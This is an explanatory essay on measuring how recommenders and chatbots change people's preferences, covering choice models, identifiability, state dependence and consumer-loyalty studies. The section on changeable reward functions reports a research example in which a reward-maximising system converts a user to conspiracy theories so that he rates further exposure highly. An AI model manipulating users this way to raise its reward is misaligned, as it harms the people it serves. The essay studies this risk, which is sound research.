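# Estimating how people's preferences change in response to AI systems

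## What does it mean to estimate how preferences change?

Recommender systems choose which videos, songs, posts or products a person sees. Chatbots hold conversations with people, who ask them about work, health and private life. Both respond to what people want and can also change it. Researchers try to measure that change, drawing on economics, psychology and machine learning.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) gives the benign example of a listener who discovers her new favourite album through a music recommender. Many standard recommendation methods cannot account for a change in taste like hers because they treat each person's tastes as fixed, even though the recommendations keep changing the tastes being estimated.

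Before a company launches a new recommender or chatbot, somebody ought to ask how it would change what its users want. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argued that designers should estimate this in advance, since whoever picks a system also picks its effects on the people who use it. They added that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

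An estimate of preference change needs to say when the preferences were measured, because experiments with chatbots show that effects can fade or grow. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that a conversation of ten minutes or less moved people's reported value priorities toward personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with a control group whose AI was not interactive. The shift had receded by the next task, which looks more like a change in what was on people's minds than a change in what they value. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short discussions moved moral judgements in both lenient and strict directions, and that the effect had grown when measured again at least two weeks later. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who shared their emotions with an AI became more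 likely to choose an AI over a human next time. They made that choice straight after the conversation, so the researchers ran a month-long study with OpenAI to test whether the effect was only due to recency.

### States, rules and records

The *preference state* is the hidden quantity that determines how much a person values each option at a given moment. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues write it as a list of numbers, one for each feature of the content. They calculate an item's value to the person by multiplying each number by the item's score on that feature and adding up the results. For example, a listener with a large positive number for jazz and a negative one for length values short jazz tracks highly.

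No database contains this list, but companies do have *logged data*, which records what a deployed system showed or said and how people responded. Conversations reveal the list no better than clicks do. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same chat history can fit several different sequences of preference states.

A *policy* is the rule by which a system decides what to show or say next, usually on the basis of the history so far. *Preference dynamics* are the rule for how the person moves:

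P(next preference state | present preference state, what the system shows or says)

The bar means "given". The dynamics describe the person and the policy describes the system. Because the two are separate, an analyst who knew the dynamics could predict how preferences would change under a policy that no company has ever deployed. Researchers either write the dynamics by hand or approximate them by training a model of the user on logs. The formula is a simplification. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues include more than preferences in the hidden state, such as what the user expects the feed to contain, because these expectations may influence what the user comes to like.

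Logs contain choices, but the dynamics concern preferences, so estimating the dynamics requires a rule that connects the two. This rule, called the *choice model*, gives the probability that a person in a given preference state will choose each option in a set. It has to be assumed because it can't be inferred from choices alone.

### The conditional logit rule

The usual choice model is conditional logit, the subject of McFadden (1972), *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. Take the value of each option on offer, raise the number e to that power, and give each option a chance equal to its share of the total:

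P(choose x) = exp(β · v(x)) / Σ exp(β · v(y))

Here v(x) is the value of option x under the person's present preference state, and the sum runs over every option y on offer. The number β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the person picks uniformly at random, and at a very large β the person nearly always picks the option with the highest value. In the course notes *The Conditional Logit Model*, Rodríguez motivates the rule by supposing that each option has an unobserved, partly random utility for each individual. Because of this randomness, a person can choose differently on two evenings even if their preferences haven't changed.

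Conditional logit has a known defect. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called it the most widely used method of its kind and praised its computational simplicity, but they objected to a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This property means that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options never depends on which other options are available. Suppose a viewer likes football clips and cooking clips equally and picks each half the time. If the app adds a second, nearly identical football clip, conditional logit gives each of the three clips a one-third chance. A real viewer would more likely keep choosing cooking about half the time and split the other half between the two football clips.

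This matters because recommenders change menus constantly. An analyst who trusted the rule and saw cooking hold steady at one half would conclude that the viewer had come to like cooking more than football, even though nothing about the viewer had changed.

### A running example

Suppose the users of a video app are each either casual or keen about some genre. When the app shows a clip from the genre, a casual user clicks with chance 0.2 and a keen user with chance 0.6. That is the choice model. (It is conditional logit with two options, click and skip. If skipping is worth 0 and β is 1, clicking is worth about −1.39 to a casual user and 0.41 to a keen one.)

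Let a be the weekly chance that a casual user turns keen, and b the weekly chance that a keen user turns casual. a is 0.15 under heavy exposure to the genre and 0.05 under light exposure, while b is 0.10 in both cases.

Call the share of keen users this week k. Next week's keen users are those who were keen and stayed so, plus those who were casual and converted:

next k = (1 − b) · k + a · (1 − k)

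The keen share stops changing when as many people join the keen group as leave it, or when a · (1 − k) = b · k. Solving for k gives a long-run keen share of a/(a + b). This is 0.15/0.25 = 0.60 under heavy exposure and 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33, under light exposure.

Under either policy, keen users click on 60% of the clips they are shown and other users click on 20%. The average click rate per clip shown is therefore 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.44 when 60% of users are keen, and 0.33 when a third are. The whole difference comes from how many people each policy has made keen.

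It takes time to get there. The distance from the long-run share shrinks each week by the factor 1 − a − b, which is 0.75 under heavy exposure and 0.85 under light. If everyone starts out casual, the keen shares go like this:

| Time since start | Keen share, heavy exposure | Keen share, light exposure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 weeks | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 8 weeks | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
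| Long run | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

A one-week trial would measure well under half of the eventual effect. An eight-week trial would slightly overstate it, because preferences settle sooner in the heavily exposed group.

### Relative to what?

Under heavy exposure, the share of keen users in the table rises from 0 to 0.60. A third of users would have become keen under light exposure anyway, so the heavy policy accounts for only part of that rise. The *induced shift* is the difference between a person's preferences under one policy and under a stated comparison policy. For the group as a whole, the induced shift from heavy rather than light exposure is 0.27 in the long run.

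Preferences also change without a recommender. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to name experiences they had planned and, for each one, six of their preferences that it might affect. For 17.5% of the events that took place or were under way, two to five of the six ratings changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that change is presumably noise in how people fill in scales, and the participants had picked preferences they thought were likely to change. Even so, anyone who compared an app's users before and after they used it would attribute to the app many changes caused by events such as a new job or a house move.

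Carroll, Dragan and colleagues consider using the user's initial preferences as the baseline for comparison, but call this very crude because it flags every change as suspect. Ideally, they would compare against a person who could find and take in all content unaided. Since no such person exists, they use a recommender that shows random content instead, and call the changes that occur under it "natural preference shifts". In their simulation, random content let users drift toward one cluster of tastes, while a recommender trained for long-run engagement drove them to a cluster on the other side of their starting point. The trained recommender's effect therefore looks smaller when measured from users' initial preferences than when measured against the random feed.

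Random content is hardly neutral either, since few people would choose such a feed. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make the comparison depend on the setting, using minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor when the system is a teaching assistant. For a company about to launch a new system, the obvious comparison is the system it already runs, because it can run the two side by side. This comparison measures only how the new system's effect differs from the old one's. If both give everyone the same heavy exposure, the induced shift is zero, and the comparison misses the 0.27 shift that both produce relative to light exposure.

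Estimating how preferences change also requires choosing what to compare. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the expected preference states under each policy. These averages can miss differences in how often people's preferences change. Suppose a policy doubled both chances in the light-exposure case, to 0.10 and 0.20. The long-run share of keen people would still be a third, but people would become keen and lose interest twice as often. Comparing whole paths through the preference states would reveal this difference.

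### Exposure and taste travel together

The obvious way to estimate the effect of exposure, comparing heavily exposed users with lightly exposed ones, can show a large gap even when exposure has no effect. Suppose it has none, and a third of users are keen for other reasons. The app, working as intended, gives heavy exposure to 80% of keen users and 20% of casual ones. Two thirds of the heavily exposed group will then be keen, against one ninth of the rest. Their click rates will be 0.47 and 0.24, a wider gap than in the running example, where exposure did change people.

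Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that something affects both who gets the exposure and the outcome. Here the confounder is people's existing taste, which is hard to adjust for because the logs do not record it. People add to the problem by seeking out what they like.

The standard way to separate the effect of exposure from existing differences between users is to assign heavy exposure at random. Keen users then end up in both groups in about equal proportion, as do users who differ in ways nobody has thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is due to the exposure. This shows that exposure changed what people click on, but the analyst still needs a choice model to conclude that it changed what they want. Choices may change because beliefs or moods have changed. For example, someone who stops ordering tuna after reading about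 mercury may like the taste as much as before.

### When the reward can change

Engineers commonly train AI systems to maximise a reward, a number that scores each outcome and is supposed to stand for what people want. The standard mathematical setting, the Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the fixed function with a family of them. Which one applies depends on the person's cognitive state, written θ, and the transition rule now covers the world and the person together:

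P(next world state, next θ | present world state, present θ, action)

They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Their θ includes anything that affects how a person evaluates an outcome, even beliefs and emotions, because, they argue, current reward-learning techniques cannot separate these from preferences. Kanwal and Tran give beliefs a separate state, but neither state is observed.

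In the main example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues' paper, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this exposure at −100, but once converted, he scores further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead, even though he objected at the outset. The paper defines a policy as having influence if the path of θ under that policy has a different probability distribution from its path under a policy of doing nothing.

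Both the incentive and the definition depend on the dynamics, which the paper takes as known, though it acknowledges that in practice somebody would have to learn them. In the running example, a system that maximises long-run clicks per clip shown gains from heavy exposure because a is 0.15 under heavy exposure and 0.05 under light exposure. If a were 0.05 under both, none of the system's gain from showing people more of the genre would come from making them keen.

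## Can a hidden preference be recovered from choices alone?

The running example gave the weekly chances a and b. A real analyst would have to estimate them from clicks, and more clicks do not always help. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. It is not identifiable if two models give it different values but each possible record has the same probability under both. Such models are *observationally equivalent*, and no amount of such data can distinguish them.

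### The scale problem

In conditional logit, choices alone can't separate the values of the options from β, the consistency of choice, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of the two. Doubling every value and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. *Nested logit* (2026) makes the same point about a version of the rule that groups similar options together. Only products and ratios are identifiable in that version, so the analyst has to fix one scale by convention.

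Setting β to 1 is harmless for data from a single period, like choosing metres over feet, but it matters when the analyst compares two periods. Suppose a viewer picks a jazz clip over a rock clip 73% of the time in January and 88% of the time in June. If β was 1 in both months, the gap in value between the clips grew from 1 to 2, meaning her preference for jazz became stronger. But the percentages would be the same if the gap stayed at 1 and β rose from 1 to 2, meaning she chose less randomly. An analyst who sets β to 1 in both months attributes the whole change to taste.

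Changes in *relative* preferences are easier to detect. Suppose a listener's estimated coefficients are 2 for jazz and −0.5 for each minute of length, so she will accept four extra minutes to get jazz. If later estimates are 4 and −1, she will still accept four extra minutes, and she may only be choosing more consistently. If they are 4 and −0.5, she will accept eight, which no change in β could produce. Even then, the analyst can't tell whether she likes jazz more or minds length less.

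Economists use the same method with prices. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes how fixing the coefficient on cost at −1 turns the other coefficients into monetary values. Most feeds have no prices, but something else people give up, such as time, could be used instead.

Adding the same amount to every option's value also leaves choices unchanged, because the common factor cancels. If a feed made someone enjoy every clip more, her choices among clips would stay the same. The running example avoided this problem by setting the value of skipping to 0, but that is also a convention. A user's choices would be the same whether she had come to enjoy the clips or to find skipping tedious.

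### Preferences as a hidden Markov model

In a *hidden Markov model*, an unseen state changes from one period to the next with fixed probabilities, and each observation depends only on the state at that moment. The running example fits this description as long as exposure stays constant. The unseen state is casual or keen, and the observation is a click or a skip.

There are four unknowns: a, b and the click rates of casual and keen users. Clicks alone can determine them because tastes persist, which makes clicks in nearby weeks go together. Suppose the app has run heavy exposure long enough for the keen share k to settle at 0.60, and it logs each user's response to one clip a week. The logs then contain four useful numbers:

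- The average click rate is 0.44.
- The share of users who click in two consecutive weeks is 0.2224. If clicks were independent it would be 0.44², or 0.1936, so the excess is 0.0288.
- For clicks two weeks apart, the excess is 0.0216.
- Subtract 0.44 from each response (1 for a click, 0 for a skip) and multiply the results for three consecutive weeks. The average product is −0.001728.

Each week, the gap between the keen share and its long-run level is multiplied by r = 1 − a − b. D is the keen click rate minus the casual one. In this model, the excess for clicks h weeks apart is k(1 − k) · D² · rʰ. Dividing 0.0216 by 0.0288 therefore gives r = 0.75, so k(1 − k) · D² = 0.0288 / 0.75 = 0.0384. The three-week average equals r² · k(1 − k)(1 − 2k) · D³, so (1 − 2k) · D = −0.08. Squaring that and adding 4 × 0.0384 gives D² = 0.16.

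So D is 0.4 or −0.4. If the analyst takes 0.4, then k = 0.6 and the click rates are 0.2 and 0.6. The transition chances are then a = k(1 − r) = 0.15 and b = (1 − k)(1 − r) = 0.10, the numbers the example started with.

Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014) proved in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models* that a hidden Markov model can be identified even if the analyst does not know the form of the choice distributions. With K states, 2K + 1 consecutive observations of a settled population are enough, under conditions on the transition probabilities and on what people do in each state. For two states, the proof requires five observations if the population has settled and eleven if it has not, as when everyone starts out casual. The number of states can also be identified among models that meet the conditions.

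The table of transition chances must have *full rank*, which for two states means that a + b must not equal 1. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, a user has a 60% chance of being keen next week whether she is keen or casual now. Her clicks are then independent from week to week, with an average rate of 0.44, so her record can't be distinguished from that of a user with a single unchanging taste who clicks 44% of the time.

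The chain must also be *ergodic*, meaning roughly that people can get from any state to any other and that the share of people in each state settles over time. If b were 0, keen users would never lose interest, and eventually everyone would be keen. Logs collected after that point would show a click rate of 0.6 but contain no data on how casual users behaved or how quickly they became keen. Logs from the launch period would be more useful because some users would still have been casual.

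Finally, the choice distributions must be *distinct*. If keen and casual users clicked good thumbnails at the same rate of 0.44, any values of a and b would fit, because people could move between liking the genre and not caring about it without affecting the logs.

### Names for states, and actions nobody took

The two solutions for D in the calculation describe the same population with the names of the states swapped. Alexandrovich and colleagues' theorem recovers states only up to this kind of relabelling. The mathematics cannot establish that people in the state with more clicks enjoy what they watch. They might be clicking out of anger or habit, even though calling that state "keen" seems safe with one genre and one click rate.

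Labels also have to match across estimates. An analyst could fit one model to last year's users and another to this year's, and accidentally swap the labels in one of them. A rise in the rate at which people become keen would then look like a rise in the rate at which they lose interest.

A more serious problem is that the logs contain no data on actions the system never took. Suppose the app has only given heavy exposure. The analyst can determine a and b under that policy from the logs. Under light exposure, a might be lower, as in the running example, or the same, in which case the induced shift is zero. Both possibilities fit the logs. To choose between them, the analyst needs data from light exposure or an assumption that holds under both policies.

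### When choices feed back into tastes

The hidden Markov model assumes that a click today has no effect on the person's later tastes, but that effect matters for recommenders. Economists have used models that drop this assumption, usually to study people who make the same decision many times. A standard example is John Rust's 1987 model of Harold Zurcher, a bus depot manager who decided each week whether to replace an engine. Researchers see the mileage and the decision, but not everything that Zurcher knew.

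In *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, Hu and Shum (2008) allow past decisions and circumstances to affect the hidden state. They proved that five periods of data are enough to recover the rule by which the hidden state and the observed variables change together, or four if the rule is the same in every period. The proof uses the fact that, given the present hidden state and observations, earlier observations carry no further information about the next one. If there are finitely many states, the analyst can arrange the observed probabilities in several matrices and combine them so that most of the unknowns cancel. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix (the directions that it only stretches) are the distributions of the next observation in each hidden state.

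This works only if different mixes of hidden states lead to different distributions of later observations. In a standard decision model, the hidden state must affect how the observed circumstances evolve as well as what the person chooses. Hu and Shum illustrate this with two versions of the bus model. If the hidden state affects only the cost of keeping the old engine, their conditions fail, because mileage after a replacement follows the same distribution whatever the hidden state. If it affects how far the bus travels, the conditions should hold.

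Bunting (2023) points out in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* that Hu and Shum's result cannot recover even lasting differences between people from their choices alone. A taste that shows up only in clicks resembles this case. This does not contradict the hidden Markov theorem, which applies to choices alone because it assumes that they don't affect the hidden preference. A study of whether watching clips changes the viewer cannot make that assumption, because it would rule out the effect being studied.

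Preferences are harder to recover when they are modeled as richer states. Hu and Shum warn that a continuous hidden state may not be identifiable when all the observations are discrete, as clicks are. Their proof also covers only a hidden state that is a single number, whereas Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe preferences with a list of numbers.

Bunting shows that a short run of choices can identify how permanent tastes are distributed across people under familiar assumptions: choices follow a logit rule, payoffs have a simple linear form, and some observed variable that matters to people varies continuously. The proof does not extend to tastes that change over time.

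### When people plan ahead

Some users of a feed plan ahead, just as Zurcher had to think about future costs. A user may skip a clip she would enjoy because she does not want the app to show her fifty more like it. Her choice reflects both what she wants now and what she expects the app to do next.

Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, examine what an analyst can learn about payoffs, the economists' term for the value of each action at each moment. In their version of the bus model the hidden influences have no memory, so there is no drifting taste to recover. The payoffs are still not identifiable. Each mileage level provides one observed number, the chance of replacing the engine, but there are two unknown payoffs, one for replacing and one for keeping. This holds even if the analyst knows the distribution of the noise in Zurcher's choices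 and how heavily he discounted the future. For a person who does not plan at all, knowing the noise distribution would at least fix the difference between the two payoffs. (Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, faces a similar ambiguity.)

If the noise distribution is known, assuming that payoffs follow a straight line in mileage can give a unique answer. If it is unknown, the data and assumptions only narrow the payoffs to a range, which is called *partial identification*. In Rust's model, this range includes values five times larger than those Norets and Tang used to generate the data. Without the straight-line assumption, it includes values that differ from the true ones by a factor of more than a thousand.

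Predictions of behaviour fared much better. For most mileage levels, the range of choice probabilities under a changed environment was small compared with sampling error. An app's analysts might predict clicks quite well while knowing very little about how much anyone values the clips. Those predictions may be enough to plan server capacity, but they will not show whether the app has changed what people want.

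Even the predictions depend on conventions that look harmless. Analysts often set the payoff of one action to zero in every situation, as the running example did for skipping. Norets and Tang prove that this can produce wrong predictions when the rule governing what follows each action changes. A new recommender changes that rule, because it responds differently to the same click. The standard logit assumption about noise can also give misleading predictions when the true noise has a different distribution, as Norets and Shimizu (2023) found in simulations in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

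### Preference entanglement

Some recommender designers try to divide a person's tastes into a stable part and a part that varies with hidden circumstances, which they call the latent environment. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, prove that this division is arbitrary without further restrictions, a problem they call *preference entanglement*.

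Two models can predict the same choices but disagree about which preferences are stable. Let s be a viewer's stable liking for video and e a mood that rises at weekends. One model scores dramas as s and comedies as s + e. A second model uses t = s + e as its measure of stable liking, and scores comedies as t and dramas as t − e. Both models give every clip the same score on every day, so they predict the same clicks. But t rises at weekends, so the second model represents a change in mood as a change in stable liking. Wang and colleagues show that any such mixing of the hidden numbers can be undone in the step that turns them into scores, so the models' predictions remain identical however many clicks are collected.

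The proposed model, CILER, removes the ambiguity by tying the distribution of the hidden environment to observed facts about the user and by requiring the environment to act on preferences through a polynomial with a fixed causal order. If these restrictions are correct and the observed facts vary enough, the changeable part is identifiable up to reordering and rescaling of its components. The guarantee also requires that hidden preferences correspond one-to-one with item scores and that the analyst can recover those scores from the interactions.

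CILER ranked items better than thirteen other methods in tests where conditions changed between training and use, including a shift from weekdays to weekends. On real data, these tests measured only prediction. Good rankings cannot show that the model has separated stable from changeable taste correctly, because a model that separated them differently but predicted the same choices would rank the items identically. The tests also involved changes in circumstances, not changes caused by a recommender. The algebra is the same for both, so a model trained on logs could include a recommender's effect in its estimate of a person's stable taste.

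### What breaks the ties

Varying the options helps reveal preferences. In the earlier example, viewers split evenly between football and cooking clips. Adding a second football clip just like the first would reduce cooking's share to a third if every viewer is indifferent between the genres and follows conditional logit, but would leave it at one half if half the viewers want only football and half want only cooking. The old logs fit both cases and everything in between, so the analyst can say only that cooking's share would lie between a third and a half. Showing the larger menu to some viewers would let the analyst measure it.

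Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026) develop a general method for computing such ranges in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, a paper partly written at Netflix. They note that the mix of tastes behind the choices can reflect different people or one person's changing moods. Useful variation can come from titles that become unavailable for reasons unrelated to viewers' tastes, or from records of what people choose when their favourite is missing.

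Choices among other options can also help with the scale problem. If the viewer who now picks jazz over rock 88% of the time has become equally consistent about football and cooking, it is more likely that she is choosing less randomly. If only her music choices have changed, a change in taste is more plausible. This inference assumes that the app did not also change how she feels about football and cooking.

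Choices can sometimes reveal a single answer instead of a range if circumstances vary finely enough. *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete-Choice Models* (2016) shows that when an observed variable varies continuously, the analyst can recover payoffs and the noise distribution up to a choice of units. With the discrete mileage levels in Norets and Tang's setting, the analyst can recover only a range. In a video app, clip length might serve as the continuous variable.

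When tastes change, the analyst needs repeated choices from the same people. In the running example, a single week of data would give only a click rate of 0.44. The calculation that recovered a and b required three consecutive weeks of data, with each user's responses linked across them.

Measurements other than choices can supply the extra trace that Hu and Shum's conditions require. Ratings are an obvious candidate, but people use rating scales differently. *Latent Order Bandits* (Carlsson, Mwai and Johansson, 2026) gives the example of two users who have the same film preferences but disagree on what deserves five stars. Its method relies on the order in which each person ranks the options and allows rating scales to differ between people. A change in order is therefore better evidence of changed taste than a rise in someone's average rating.

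Learning about light exposure requires the app to try it, preferably on randomly chosen users. The logs would then contain the missing transitions, and the analyst could estimate a and b separately in each group. If the estimated click rates in the two hidden states were 0.2 and 0.6 in both groups, it would be natural to treat the states as the same and compare how often people move between them. If the estimates were 0.2 and 0.6 under light exposure but 0.3 and 0.7 under heavy exposure, the analyst would have to decide whether heavily exposed users like the genre more in each state or have only become more willing to click.

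## Did the person change, or do people simply differ?

People who clicked on a genre last week are more likely to click on it this week. Watching may have given them a taste for it, or they may have liked it all along. An app that gets someone to click once will make them more likely to click again only if watching changes their preferences.

Economists met the same problem in employment records. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, used the term *true state dependence* for cases where an experience alters a person's preferences, prices or constraints, so that she later behaves differently from an otherwise identical person who did not have it. In *spurious state dependence*, past behaviour predicts present behaviour only because of *heterogeneity*, meaning lasting differences between people that nobody has measured.

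Heckman's example was a dispute about unemployment. Phelps had argued that a short-term policy that gets people into work also lowers unemployment in the long run, because they gain experience that keeps them employable. Cripps and Tarling assumed that some people are more prone to unemployment than others, in which case the policy has no lasting effect. Both views predict that people who were unemployed last year are more likely to be unemployed this year.

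### Heckman's urns

Heckman pictured each person drawing a ball from her own urn in every period. If the ball is red, the event happens, which here means that she clicks. He described four versions:

- **Identical urns.** Everyone has the same mix of balls and puts each ball back. Past draws carry no information about later ones.
- **Different urns.** People have different mixes, which never change. Someone who has drawn many red balls probably has a redder urn, so her past predicts her future, but no draw affects the next one. The state dependence is spurious.
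- **Reinforced urns.** Everyone starts with the same mix, and each red draw adds more red balls. The state dependence is true.
- **Drifting urns.** Everyone starts with the same mix, and after each draw some balls are swapped at random for others, whatever colour came up. Past draws predict later ones, but less and less well as time passes.

In drifting urns, as in the hidden Markov model in the previous section, tastes change, but not because of clicks. In the running example, exposure makes casual users keen whether or not they click. So finding that clicks have no effect on later clicks wouldn't show that the app has no effect on tastes.

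The simplest test for true state dependence is to regress this week's choice on last week's across everyone in the data. Heckman showed that this overstates the effect of past choices when people differ, because people who are generally more likely to click also tend to have clicked last week. His remedy was to give each person their own intercept, which represents how often they usually click. This requires long records, because an intercept estimated from a few choices is too noisy to remove the bias cleanly.

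Heckman found that past work made later work more likely for married women past their childbearing years, even after he allowed for differences between the women. The effect was weak for younger women. Methods that handled the differences badly greatly overstated the effect of past work. The unmeasured influences on employment also faded over time, as in the drifting urns, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that part of them stayed fixed for each woman.

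### Two populations with the same two-week record

Suppose an app shows each user one clip a week. In population A, half the users click with probability 0.8 every week, and the other half with probability 0.2. In population B, everyone is alike. Half of them click in the first week, and after that each user clicks with probability 0.68 if they clicked the week before and 0.32 if they skipped.

In both populations, half the users click in any given week. The share who click in two consecutive weeks is ½(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.34 in A and 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34 in B. The shares with each of the other possible two-week records also match, so an analyst with two weeks of data could not tell A from B, however many users the data covered.

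The difference matters when predicting the effect of an intervention. If the app could get a random group of users to click this week, next week's click rate in that group would still be 0.5 in A. In B it would be 0.68, compared with 0.32 if the app had made the same people skip. That gap of 0.36 would shrink to 0.13 a week later and to 0.05 the week after.

Three weeks of data separate the populations:

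| Record over three weeks | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Click, click, click | 0.260 | 0.231 |
| Click, click, skip | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Click, skip, click | 0.080 | 0.051 |
| Skip, click, click | 0.080 | 0.109 |

(Swapping clicks and skips gives the other four records, with the same chances.) In A, the order of a person's choices doesn't matter, so the three records with two clicks are equally common. In B, clicks tend to fall in consecutive weeks, so the record with a skip between two clicks is rarer than the other two. A and B also differ in whether older choices help predict the next one. In A, people who clicked last week click again with chance 0.76 if they also clicked the week before, and 0.50 if they skipped. In B, the chance is 0.68 either way, because only the last choice matters.

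But three weeks are enough only because A and B are the sole candidates. In another population, C, the urns drift. Each user's chance of clicking is either 0.9 or 0.1, and each week it has about a 22% chance of switching to the other value, whatever she clicked. In C, 24.0% of users click three weeks in a row. A blend of 32% A users and 68% B users gives the same share and matches C on every other three-week record. Yet clicks affect two thirds of the people in the blend and no one in C. A fourth week would distinguish the two, since 27.8% of users in C click in both the first and fourth weeks, compared with 28.6% in the blend. Detecting a gap that small would take tens of thousands of users.

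### How many periods are enough?

Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, explain the basic requirement by counting. Suppose there are two types of people, past choices have no effect, and each type's click rate can vary from week to week. Over T weeks there are 2T + 1 unknowns, which are the 2T click rates and the share of people who belong to one of the types. The data provide the share of people with each possible click record, which gives 2ᵀ − 1 independent numbers because the shares must sum to one. Two weeks give three numbers for five unknowns, and three weeks give seven numbers for seven unknowns. Hall and Zhou had already shown that with three weeks the solution is unique apart from the names of the types, provided the types differ enough.

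State dependence breaks this argument because one week's choice affects the next. In *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) report that six periods are enough if only the last choice matters and the rules don't change over time. They look at people who made the same choice in weeks one, three and five, such as a click each time. Within a type, these people's choices in weeks two, four and six are independent, so the analyst again has three unconnected periods.

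Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in this result. The analyst has to run the procedure once for people who clicked in the odd weeks and again for people who skipped. Each run returns the types in an arbitrary order, so the analyst can't tell from the procedure which type in one run matches which type in the other. Suppose the two types' chances of clicking are 0.9 and 0.6 after a click, and 0.5 and 0.2 after a skip. If the type with a 0.9 chance after a click has a 0.5 chance after a skip, a click raises both types' chances by 0.4. If that type has a 0.2 chance after a skip, a click raises its chance by 0.7 and the other type's by 0.1.

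Higgins and Jochmans proved that when only the last choice matters, four periods are enough to recover everything, including the pairing. If the last p choices matter, 3 + p periods are needed. When the choices are clicks and skips, the types must differ in their chance of clicking both after a click and after a skip, and how they start out must meet a further condition. Four weeks of clicks are enough for only two types of people, and six weeks are enough for four.

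These results assume that types are permanent, so they cover different urns and reinforced urns but not drifting ones. If tastes also drift, the analyst needs conditions like Hu and Shum's from the previous section.

### Records that start in the middle

The *initial-conditions problem* arises because most records begin long after the behaviour did. For example, a household may have bought margarine for twenty years before a supermarket panel starts recording its purchases, so the brand it is loyal to on the first recorded trip already reflects its tastes.

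In population A, 80% of the people who click in the first recorded week are the type who click with chance 0.8, and the rest click with chance 0.2. The group's click rate in the second week is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while the rate among those who skipped in the first week is 0.32. An analyst who assumes that the first click was unrelated to taste will attribute the whole gap to the click, although clicks have no effect in A.

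The opposite mistake is to assume that nobody had any loyalty when the record began. If some people did, their first recorded choices partly reflect that loyalty, but the analyst will attribute those choices to taste alone and so underestimate loyalty.

### Loyalty to margarine and orange juice

Marketing researchers have spent decades trying to separate loyalty from taste, and their studies are a good test of the methods because the data are unusually rich. The standard model adds one term to the conditional logit rule:

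value of a brand = household's taste for it − price sensitivity × price + γ (if it was the last brand bought)

γ measures loyalty. It multiplies the odds of choosing the last brand over any other by exp(γ), so a γ of 0.67 roughly doubles the odds and a γ of 1.14 roughly triples them.

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, fitted this model to margarine purchases by 429 households and orange juice purchases by 355. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that tastes follow a bell curve across households. If some households love a brand and others dislike it, a single bell curve misses the split, and the resulting repeat purchases can inflate γ. Dubé and colleagues combined several bell curves so that the distribution could take almost any shape. Tastes were far from bell-shaped, but loyalty remained, worth 28% of the price of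 margarine and 21% of the price of orange juice for the median household.

They then shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips. If γ had only captured differences in taste, the loyalty term would have improved the fit just as much on the shuffled data, since order doesn't matter in a population like A. Instead, it no longer improved the fit.

Shuffling can't rule out drifting tastes, which also make nearby purchases alike, so Dubé and colleagues used discounts to test for drift. If a household tries a brand only because it is discounted, its tastes haven't changed, so under drift alone it should go back to its usual brand afterwards. Loyalty was about as strong after discounted purchases as after others. It also didn't weaken when a shop display drew attention to rival brands, or as households gained experience with a brand, so neither the effort of searching the shelves nor learning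 about quality seemed likely to explain it.

Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, went back to the same margarine data to deal with the initial-conditions problem. Their method treats each household's starting loyalty as unknown and draws it from the pattern that the household's own tastes would produce in the long run. They compared it with the two shortcuts, both on the real data and on simulated shoppers whose average γ was 1:

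| Assumption about loyalty at the start | Simulated shoppers (true γ = 1) | Margarine data |
|---|---|---|
| There was none | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| It was unrelated to taste | 3.04 | 3.10 |
| It followed from the household's tastes | 1.07 | 1.14 |

Simonov and colleagues estimate that the shortcuts bias results by up to a factor of 2 to 2.5. Long records reduce this bias less than one might expect. The simulated shoppers made 30 trips each, but 45% of them never changed the brand they were loyal to, so their records gave little information about what happens after a switch. The bias nearly vanished only with 100 purchases per household, which would take well over a decade to collect.

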